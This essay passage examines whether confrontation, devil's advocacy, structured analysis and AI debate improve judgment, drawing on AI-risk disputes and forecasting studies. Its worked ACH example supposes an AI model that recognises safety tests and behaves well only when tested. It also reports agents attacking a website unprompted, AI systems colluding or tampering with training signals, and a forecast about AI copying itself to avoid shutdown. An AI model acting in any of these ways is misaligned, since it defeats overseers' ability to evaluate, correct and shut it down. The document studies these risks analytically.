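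"Radical" in "radical confrontation" describes how fiercely people oppose each other. In the terms used earlier, radical confrontation is hostile critique, which need not reject anyone's premises. An adversarial collaboration would be a form of critical bridging. Salvaggio's conference sounds like coexistence, with everyone in the same room and nobody contesting the main assumption.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but their case depends partly on their definitions. They define confrontation as an attempt to discredit people and bridging as a good-faith search for common ground, so few readers would choose confrontation. A well-documented boycott, or a polite refusal to take a company's money, doesn't fit neatly into any of their four categories. They do accept that confrontation can be valuable when it is based on careful research, and they blame much of the damage on hasty blog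 posts and social media.

Working apart also makes groups less likely to copy each other's mistakes. The Soviet missile estimates showed that a second opinion helps most when it errs in the opposite direction from the first. Ethics and safety researchers who spent years in the same workshops might come to share blind spots as well as vocabulary. But independence is useful only if someone eventually compares the two groups' conclusions, and people who have disengaged from each other are unlikely to do that.

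### What 3,550 papers have in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared publications in AI ethics and AI safety up to July 2025 to find out where bridging could start. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the two main conferences, which both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier survey with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They left out blog posts.

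The two researchers first used software to compare the vocabulary of the two collections and measure how similar the texts were. Then they listed 116 kinds of risk and 149 kinds of remedy, dividing each list between the two fields. One of them read every title and abstract in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from the combined list. The second pass showed the overlap, because a paper from one field could be assigned a category from the other's list.

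Most of the differences were expected. Ethics papers dealt above all with biased automated decisions. They also covered environmental damage, algorithmic management of workers, and the lack of ways to challenge a decision, which safety papers rarely discussed. Only safety papers paid much attention to AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other or tamper with their training signals. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, a method ethics researchers had not adopted.

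Both fields worried about seven kinds of risk:

- systems whose workings nobody can explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- conditions that change after training
- deliberate misuse

Safety and ethics papers also shared several remedies, such as finding out what people value and training a system to respect it. Safety papers had grown more like the average ethics paper over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain part of the recent convergence, because these tools make all academic prose sound alike.

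None of this shows that joint work would improve anyone's judgment. A category records a paper's subject but not its conclusion. Both fields study explanations, for example, but ethics researchers mostly want them in order to hold someone responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Both also study models that anyone can download, but the ethics papers focus on accountability and the safety papers on misuse, and two people starting from those different concerns could recommend opposite laws.

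The study also has no measure of success. Showing that mixing helps would require comparing mixed teams with equally well-funded teams from one field on errors found or forecasts made. The overlap depends on one person's reading of abstracts, and no second reader checked how often another expert would choose the same categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding, lobbying and ideology, which they didn't examine, may drive the hostility. They add that their focus on problems the fields share may lead them to undervalue confrontation where a compromise would only shield a company from criticism.

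The map is still helpful for deciding where to begin. Benchmarks look like the best candidate. Researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks mislead, and a joint team could check whether a particular one does without first agreeing on whether AI will take over the world.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers said in their own announcement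 that Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

The signers probably agree on little else. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The list includes the leaders of PauseAI, the ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the director of an alignment research centre at Berkeley. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 within a week.

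Such a mixture is evidence that distrust of Anthropic doesn't depend on one theory about AI. The mixture was possible partly because the statement is so short. Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI can't want the same thing from the company, but the statement only calls on people to "reject" its attempt to gain power and doesn't ask Anthropic to do anything. The form for signing has no room for comments, so nobody can tell which charges a signer cares about. A different statement, on superintelligence, gave each signer 600 characters to explain their position. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* points out that signing has another benefit, because employees who speak publicly make it easier for their colleagues to do the same. This may be the best argument that open letters improve judgment, since private meetings can hide how many insiders are worried.

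Some signers argued the case at greater length elsewhere. Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges Anthropic by its own reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Anthropic's leaders say that they can't stop the race and can at least run it more safely than others. Soares isn't sure whether that can justify building something that might kill everyone, but he thinks anyone who accepts the argument must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that made building it necessary. This is radical criticism that Anthropic could answer, because Soares says what the company would have to do differently.

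Amodei had already answered several of the statement's charges in October. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living and had published a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei called the first four items, such as deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, ordinary business. He defended the weaker pledges because he thought the company needed flexibility. He granted that the company could have handled the last three items better. One of these was a letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration had caused incidents in which the company's AI hacked outsiders, a claim the company later walked back.

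Before turning to Calvin's items, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety that cost it money: supporting a Californian AI safety law, blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

Both lists are largely accurate, but they concern different questions. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. Calvin and the signers doubt that any such sacrifices are enough for a company that is speeding up the development it warns about. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires, which seems right.

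The statement did not visibly trouble investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the organisation behind the statement, that the offering was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion. Few large buyers would have had time to reconsider with one day's notice.

### What happened next

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic appeared to make a concession. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that it had also delayed training.

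The signers' statement would at most have sped up these steps, because Amodei was already moving in this direction. He announced them in the sequel to his September essay, which he had written two months before anyone signed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names two things that had changed his mind, and neither was pressure from critics. The first was the speed of progress since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, as Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei's own account can't settle the matter, though, because a chief executive has obvious reasons not to say that an open letter forced him to act.

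The change also falls short of what many signers want. Their main charge concerns AI that improves itself, which happens inside the company before any release. A delay in training might affect that, but a pause in releases alone would not. Amodei still rejects a general pause in development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a day after the essay, offers a useful contrast with the open letter by welcoming the essay as a step in the right direction and naming two precise disagreements. One is whether a country acting alone could make the risks very small. Amodei could reply to that, and readers could judge his answer.

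### What would show that confrontation works better

To show that confrontation was the better choice, critics would need a case in which they asked a company privately for a particular change, failed to get it, and then won it through public pressure. The change would also have to be a good one, since companies sometimes give in to mistaken demands.

The most promising case concerns Anthropic's severance agreements. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, these contained concealed clauses that stopped former employees from criticising the company, and Anthropic dropped them only after a public outcry over similar agreements at OpenAI. If that is accurate, the outcry achieved something valuable, because people who have worked on a company's safety measures are among the best placed to find fault with them. But the outcry was directed at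 OpenAI, so nobody had to confront Anthropic itself. A record of who objected inside Anthropic, and what answer they got, would make the case stronger.

Critics cannot always raise their objections privately. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices, but critics had not seen it and so could not have objected in a meeting. After the leak, the company's head of federal affairs explained the bill in public, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the explanation dealt with details and missed the main fault. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled it better. The leak led to an explanation and a partial admission that politeness would not have produced.

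The correction to the LEAP survey is a case against confrontation, since Yarrow Bouchard got it by recruiting titotal and didn't need to organise a protest. A critic who has failed once may do better to find an ally than to start a campaign, at least if a third party can check the error.

The organisers of an open letter could make its effects much easier to judge by asking for a specific change by a set date, such as the return of Anthropic's commitment to pause. They could also publish their earlier private requests and the company's answers. If Anthropic then changed its policy and its competitors did not, the letter would be a plausible cause. If all the companies changed together, a new law or an alarming incident would be a better explanation.

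They would also have to watch whether confrontation leads companies to disclose less. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, and Ball quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball took this as support for a long-standing criticism of such reports, which was fair. But a company that expects critics to quote every admission in their next open letter has a reason to publish fewer of them, and outside researchers would then have less to check.

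## Whether assigned opposition improves decisions

The people who signed the statement against Anthropic presumably believed it. An organisation that can't find such critics, or can't show them its secrets, may ask a colleague to act as the critic instead. An appointed critic can still be sincere. The CIA appointed Team B, but its members argued for views they already held, which a devil's advocate need not do. If criticism works better when the critic believes it, that weakens the case for devil's advocates but not for rival teams like Team B.

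### Devil's advocates and rival plans

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company. In some groups, part of the group wrote a plan and the rest attacked it as devil's advocates. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides argue for their plans in turn. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus. Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

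One reason may be that groups seeking consensus waste some of their members' ability. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced better work than their average member did alone, and made better use of individual ability than consensus groups did.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on which method was better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time the devil's advocates produced better assumptions, though they took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game in which dialectical inquiry put their companies in the best long-term position. Its users were also the most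 satisfied, so conflict need not damage a group's goodwill. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of devil's advocacy as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

In the 1986 study, a "better" plan was one that raters judged to be better. Janet Sniezek used a stricter measure, the percentage error of numerical forecasts. Collins's *Improving deliberation* reports that dialectical argument reduced the error in her study by 1.3%, consensus by 0.8%, and the Delphi method, in which members revise their estimates after seeing anonymous ones from the others, by 2.3%. The largest reduction, 7.5%, came when groups chose one member to decide for everyone. These members would have done better alone, because they moved towards the group's average after the discussion and their error rose by 8.5%. The groups were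 small and made up of undergraduates, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the results give little reason to expect that a staged argument will improve a forecast.

### Role-play and real disagreement

Doing better than a group that hears no criticism is a fairly weak test of assigned opposition. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed in two experiments, both published in 2001. She describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

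In the first experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had programmed all the messages, which told each participant that two of the others agreed with her. The fourth person appeared to agree too, to argue sincerely for a high award, or to argue for one because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments. Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their initial view.

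In the second experiment, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. Some groups had no dissenter. In the rest, an accomplice typed the same prepared objections, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Participants with a devil's advocate knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. Everyone then listed as many solutions as possible. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, but a devil's advocate made no significant difference in any of the three conditions, even when participants knew that she believed what she was arguing.

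Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter shows courage by holding out against a majority, which makes the others consider that they may be wrong. They treat a role-player differently because they know that nothing they say can change the role-player's mind. That probably leaves them with a list of objections to rebut, and each rebuttal makes their original view feel safer. They may end up more confident than a group that heard no objections, and believe they have tested their plan.

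The researchers wrote the sincere dissenters' lines too. This was a sensible way to hold the arguments constant, but it meant the experiments measured the effect of *believing* that a critic is sincere. They left out what a real opponent may add, such as better arguments and a willingness to spend weeks looking for mistakes, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* forecast. The true advantage of sincere critics could therefore be larger. But neither task had a correct answer, and a balanced list of thoughts is only a promising sign of good judgment.

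Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that the more members of a group had favoured the same option before a discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. They found the same pattern among managers. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested whether real disagreement or a devil's advocate reduced this bias, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option, in others one disagreed with the other two, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

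These results support role-play more than Nemeth's do. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reviewed their group's experiments and concluded that a devil's advocate makes the search less biased, but by less than a real dissenter does. The two may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied how far groups making repeated investment decisions persisted with a losing choice. Groups persisted less when their members had disagreed at the outset and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role makes members in the minority feel freer to keep talking.

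Nemeth allows one substitute for a real dissenter. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she recommends spending several days writing out the case against one's own decision and then answering questions about it. This is plausible, since days of work might turn up a real problem that ten minutes of role-play would miss, but she cites no experiment for it.

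### A procedure in place of an opponent

Intelligence agencies have also tried to use a procedure to provide the benefits of an opponent. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, to stop analysts from collecting evidence for a favourite explanation. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the method "surprisingly effective" and "proven". After the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 American law required analysts to use structured techniques, of which ACH is among the best known.

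The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent). After removing evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, the analyst adds up only the negative scores, because most evidence fits several hypotheses and it is easy to find support for a wrong one. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

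Suppose that a company's new AI model misbehaves in safety tests much less often than the old one did. Perhaps the new training worked (A), perhaps the model recognises the tests and behaves well only in them (B), or perhaps a fault in the tests hides bad behaviour (C). An analyst might fill in the table like this:

| Evidence | A: training worked | B: model recognises tests | C: tests are faulty |
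|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reports that the model remarked on being tested | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A memo repeats the engineer's report | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A blog post describes the memo | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bad behaviour is just as rare in ordinary use | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of negative scores | −3 | −2 | −5 |

The training probably worked, although the analyst concludes that the model is putting on an act. Suppose the model had a 40% chance of making such a remark under A or C and a 60% chance under B, and that good behaviour in ordinary use has an 80% chance under A but only an 8% chance under B or C. All three reports go back to one remark, so it should count once. If the hypotheses were equally likely to begin with, their relative weights are now 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A, 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 for B and 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 for C. Dividing each weight by their total of 0.4 gives probabilities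 of 80%, 12% and 8%.

The table would be misleading even without double counting. If the three reports had described three independent remarks, A would still have a probability of 70% and B only 23%, yet the table would look the same. Each remark is weak evidence because it is only one and a half times as likely under B as under A, while the finding about ordinary use is ten times as likely under A as under B. But on ACH's scale, strong evidence against a hypothesis counts at most twice as much as weak evidence, so three weak items outweigh one strong one.

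Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH has no rule for overlapping evidence. An alert analyst would merge the three reports, and ACH would then give the right answer. But in an earlier experiment they describe, ACH users scored two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

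The totals also depend on each analyst's threshold for scoring an item −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against one hypothesis and three items count more heavily against another. They all score the first hypothesis at −5, but with different thresholds they could score the second at −6, −5 and −3, and so reach three different verdicts from the same opinions.

### How analysts did with and without it

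The most direct test used a problem whose answer could be calculated. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, asked 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them new to the job, which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. Half, chosen at random, had just taken an ACH course and had to use the method. The others could work as they liked.

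The correct probabilities, assuming the traits were independent within each tribe, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. ACH users missed them by 26 percentage points on average and the other analysts by 21, while random numbers would have missed by 33. With so few people, the gap between the two groups could be chance, but it doesn't favour ACH. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. ACH users were much better at judging which traits were informative, but this did not improve their final answers.

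Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started, and averaging groups of three was enough for much of the gain.

These large improvements are less impressive than they look, because random answers improved about as much. Both steps pull wild numbers towards the middle. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have missed by 13.5 points, and someone who ignored the man's traits and copied the four population shares would have missed by about 9.5. Even after averaging, fifty analysts therefore barely beat the population shares, which the problem had given them. Averaging did help them put the tribes in the right order, which it couldn't do for random answers, so the analysts' answers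 did reflect some knowledge.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports a similar result from another experiment. Neither ACH nor a method that broke the calculation into steps made people more accurate, while recalibration and averaging produced large gains. The case for pooling is less settled outside the laboratory. Mandel and colleagues cited a classified prediction market that had beaten ordinary intelligence analysis, but a year later Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of that claim.

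Real intelligence rarely comes as exact percentages, as defenders of ACH can fairly object, so Karvetski and Mandel tested the method with less precise evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist, using evidence that was expressed in words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. The task had no right answer, so they checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with each other and with that person's own reading of the evidence, and found that ACH gave no advantage.

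Another problem with the 2018 experiment is that the two groups' methods overlapped. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80% of the analysts left to themselves drew up a similar table anyway, while most of the ACH group disregarded the rule about using only inconsistent evidence. The trial is therefore better evidence about teaching ACH than about following it exactly.

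It is also unclear how many analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to cure. Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts tasks designed to detect people who rely only on supporting evidence, and most of the analysts did not do so. In a separate test with 161 university students and staff, the standard ACH table did not reduce that bias, but a version with the hypotheses in rows did. Dhami and colleagues also describe a trial with 191 law students. Whether or not they had learned ACH, the students looked mainly for evidence that could clear a suspect.

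ACH does leave a record. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that colleagues can review and revise a structured assessment as events develop. I think this is the best reason to fill in such a table, though the record helps only if someone else reads it. A reader of the example above could spot that three of the rows have the same source.

### Two AI advisers or one

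Assigned opposition looks better when a third person has to decide between the two sides. AI safety researchers have proposed using this arrangement to supervise AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person judges the debate. The researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three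 rounds, and the judge could question both. In the comparison, a single copy argued for a side picked at random. The judges then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and these are the percentages of correct answers before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

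Debates improved accuracy by about seven percentage points both for mainstream judges, who already trusted the experts, and for sceptics. Mainstream judges were right 15.2 points more often after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because hearing a single adviser made them less accurate. When judges had started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges ended up wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics.

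Confidence followed a similar pattern. Rahman and colleagues used a measure that rises when people become surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. Debate raised it by 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. A single adviser lowered it by 12.6 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 6.9 for sceptics, though that rise could be due to chance. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong throughout gained about twice as much confidence from one adviser as from a debate. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25.

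The single adviser was easy to beat, though, because it argued for the false answer about half the time. Combining the published figures shows that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. Debate, at 70%, was much worse than an honest adviser and much better than a dishonest one, so it offers some protection to people who can't tell which they have. The experiment also doesn't show that the arguing itself helped, since nobody tested whether judges would do as well by just reading the best evidence for each side.

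Nemeth's results are compatible with this because her participants were defending their own views against someone they knew was acting. The COVID judges took no part in the argument, and it hardly mattered whether either copy of GPT-4o believed its side. A company that uses a devil's advocate might therefore get more from the exercise if someone other than the plan's author judges the result.

### From short tasks to a long dispute

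These experiments were all far shorter than the argument about AI risk. Nemeth's participants were hearing the objections for the first time, whereas alignment researchers have heard the main ones for years and have replies ready. A sincere critic might therefore have less effect on them. But a critic who persists for years might have more, since Nemeth thinks persistence is part of what makes dissent work. An experiment with eight rounds at a computer is too short to test which is true.

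Over time, people may start to believe the position they were assigned to argue. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* reviews research suggesting that expert witnesses tend to favour the side that hired them. Most of this research comes from real cases, where lawyers may simply have hired experts who already agreed with them. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 159 mock experts to the defence, the prosecution or the court. They told half of the experts to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). According to Product on Purpose's guide *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), the experts still stressed evidence that suited their side, and ACH didn't prevent it. A permanent red team could likewise come to believe its own objections,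 which might make it more persuasive but would also make it less willing to report that a plan is sound.

The accuracy results depend on having something to check. The COVID debaters could cite scientific papers, and experts had already settled the answers. No paper can settle whether a future AI system will seek power, so a debate on that question might reward eloquence more than truth. Averaging forecasts wouldn't help much if the forecasters all made the same mistake. Someone adding up the reasons to expect rapid progress could easily count METR's time-horizon trend, a forecast built on it and an essay about the forecast as three separate reasons, which is the mistake in the ACH table.

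The finding most likely to apply to alignment research is that people who already agree look for information that supports their view. It held for managers as well as students, and it doesn't depend on the subject being easy to check. To counter this, alignment researchers have little need to assign someone to argue against them, since plenty of people sincerely think they are wrong. The exception is a decision that rests on confidential evidence, such as whether to release a model. Even then, a company could ask a real sceptic to sign a confidentiality agreement before it asks an employee to argue a view they don't hold.

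## Whether long engagement changes minds about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people who disagree about AI risk to work through each other's arguments, and recorded their forecasts before and after. Participants had weeks or months and good reasons to listen, but most of the disagreement remained both times.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations, which gave participants a reason to look for arguments that would convince the other side.

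According to the summary in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI-caused catastrophes, a wider category, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the difference was greatest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. They were often closer on near-term questions. The specialists expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened years earlier than either group forecast.

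Some participants and readers blamed the format. One participant, Damien Laird, recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled over the months. Another, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought the recent advances were hype. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too many other questions to think about. If they were right, a longer and more focused discussion between better-prepared people should have produced more agreement.

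### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a study later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2025). The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The organisers also chose 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

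The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Most of the sceptics attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the charity that paid for the study.

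| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The individual forecasts suggest that debate had little to do with the median's fall from 25% to 20%. The median fell because the person in the middle lowered their forecast by that amount, on the grounds that influential people had begun to take the risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were reacting to it. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited reactions of this kind or the prospect of regulation. A fourth had found the record of modern humans driving other human species extinct less bleak than expected. A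 fifth, partly because of the forum discussions, put more weight on an AI takeover that leaves some people alive. The sixth gave no reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering that an AI might have no connection with humans, which may be the clearest case of a sceptic accepting an argument from the concerned group. Another doubled a very low forecast only because most other people's were higher.

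Fifteen of the 22 forecasters (68%) changed their forecast for a reason other than a typing error. By comparison, 34% of participants told Isch and colleagues that an adversarial collaboration had changed someone's beliefs. But four of the 15 moved away from the other group, and most of the changes were tiny compared with the distance between the groups, so the share of people who change their minds is a poor guide to how much a debate has settled.

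Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or disagreed about something more basic than AI.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The researchers compared each group's arguments for its own view with the other group's arguments for that view, and found them similar. As reasons for skepticism, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. As reasons for concern, both wrote that AI is advancing quickly, that alignment is technically difficult, and that developers have incentives to be careless.

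Each group left arguments out of its summary of the other's case. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right. The concerned group omitted two of the sceptics' main points, that 2100 is too soon and that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. Elsewhere in the survey, two concerned participants did mention delays in putting AI to use. The concerned group's omissions still matter, because Rosenberg and colleagues identify timing and the goals of AI systems as major sources of the long-run disagreement.

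The comparison also shows only what each group could produce collectively. If one of 11 people mentioned an argument, it could appear on the group's list even if the other ten had never grasped it. Nobody asked the participants whether the other side had summarised their views fairly. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics as a group and three were dissatisfied. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was not. Some people on both sides still complained of misunderstandings.

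Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The participants clearly knew the main arguments on the other side, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain a gap this large, but they may still have failed to see why anyone found those arguments convincing.

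### How to measure a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would resolve by 2030. Each participant spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every question, participants estimated how likely it was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, that the crux event would happen, and that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if the crux event did happen.

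A person's current forecast, the probability she gives an event, and her forecast if the event happens together determine what her forecast must be if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she will raise her forecast to 28%. That case contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8 percentage points, to her 20%. The remaining 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that it doesn't happen, so her forecast in that case has to be 10.2 / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

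Alice therefore expects her estimate either to rise by 8 points, with a 35% chance, or to fall by 4.3 points, with a 65% chance. Weighted by its probability, each change comes to about 2.8 points, so the two cancel out. This follows from the law of total probability and holds for everyone whose forecasts are consistent. They can expect new evidence to change their minds, but they can't expect it to raise or lower their estimates on average. If Alice expected her estimate to have risen to 25% on average by 2030, she should say 25% now.

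One sceptic in the project had a forecast of one in 100 million. Asked how likely the next seven years were to change it, the sceptic said about 50%, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. In the sceptic's words, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

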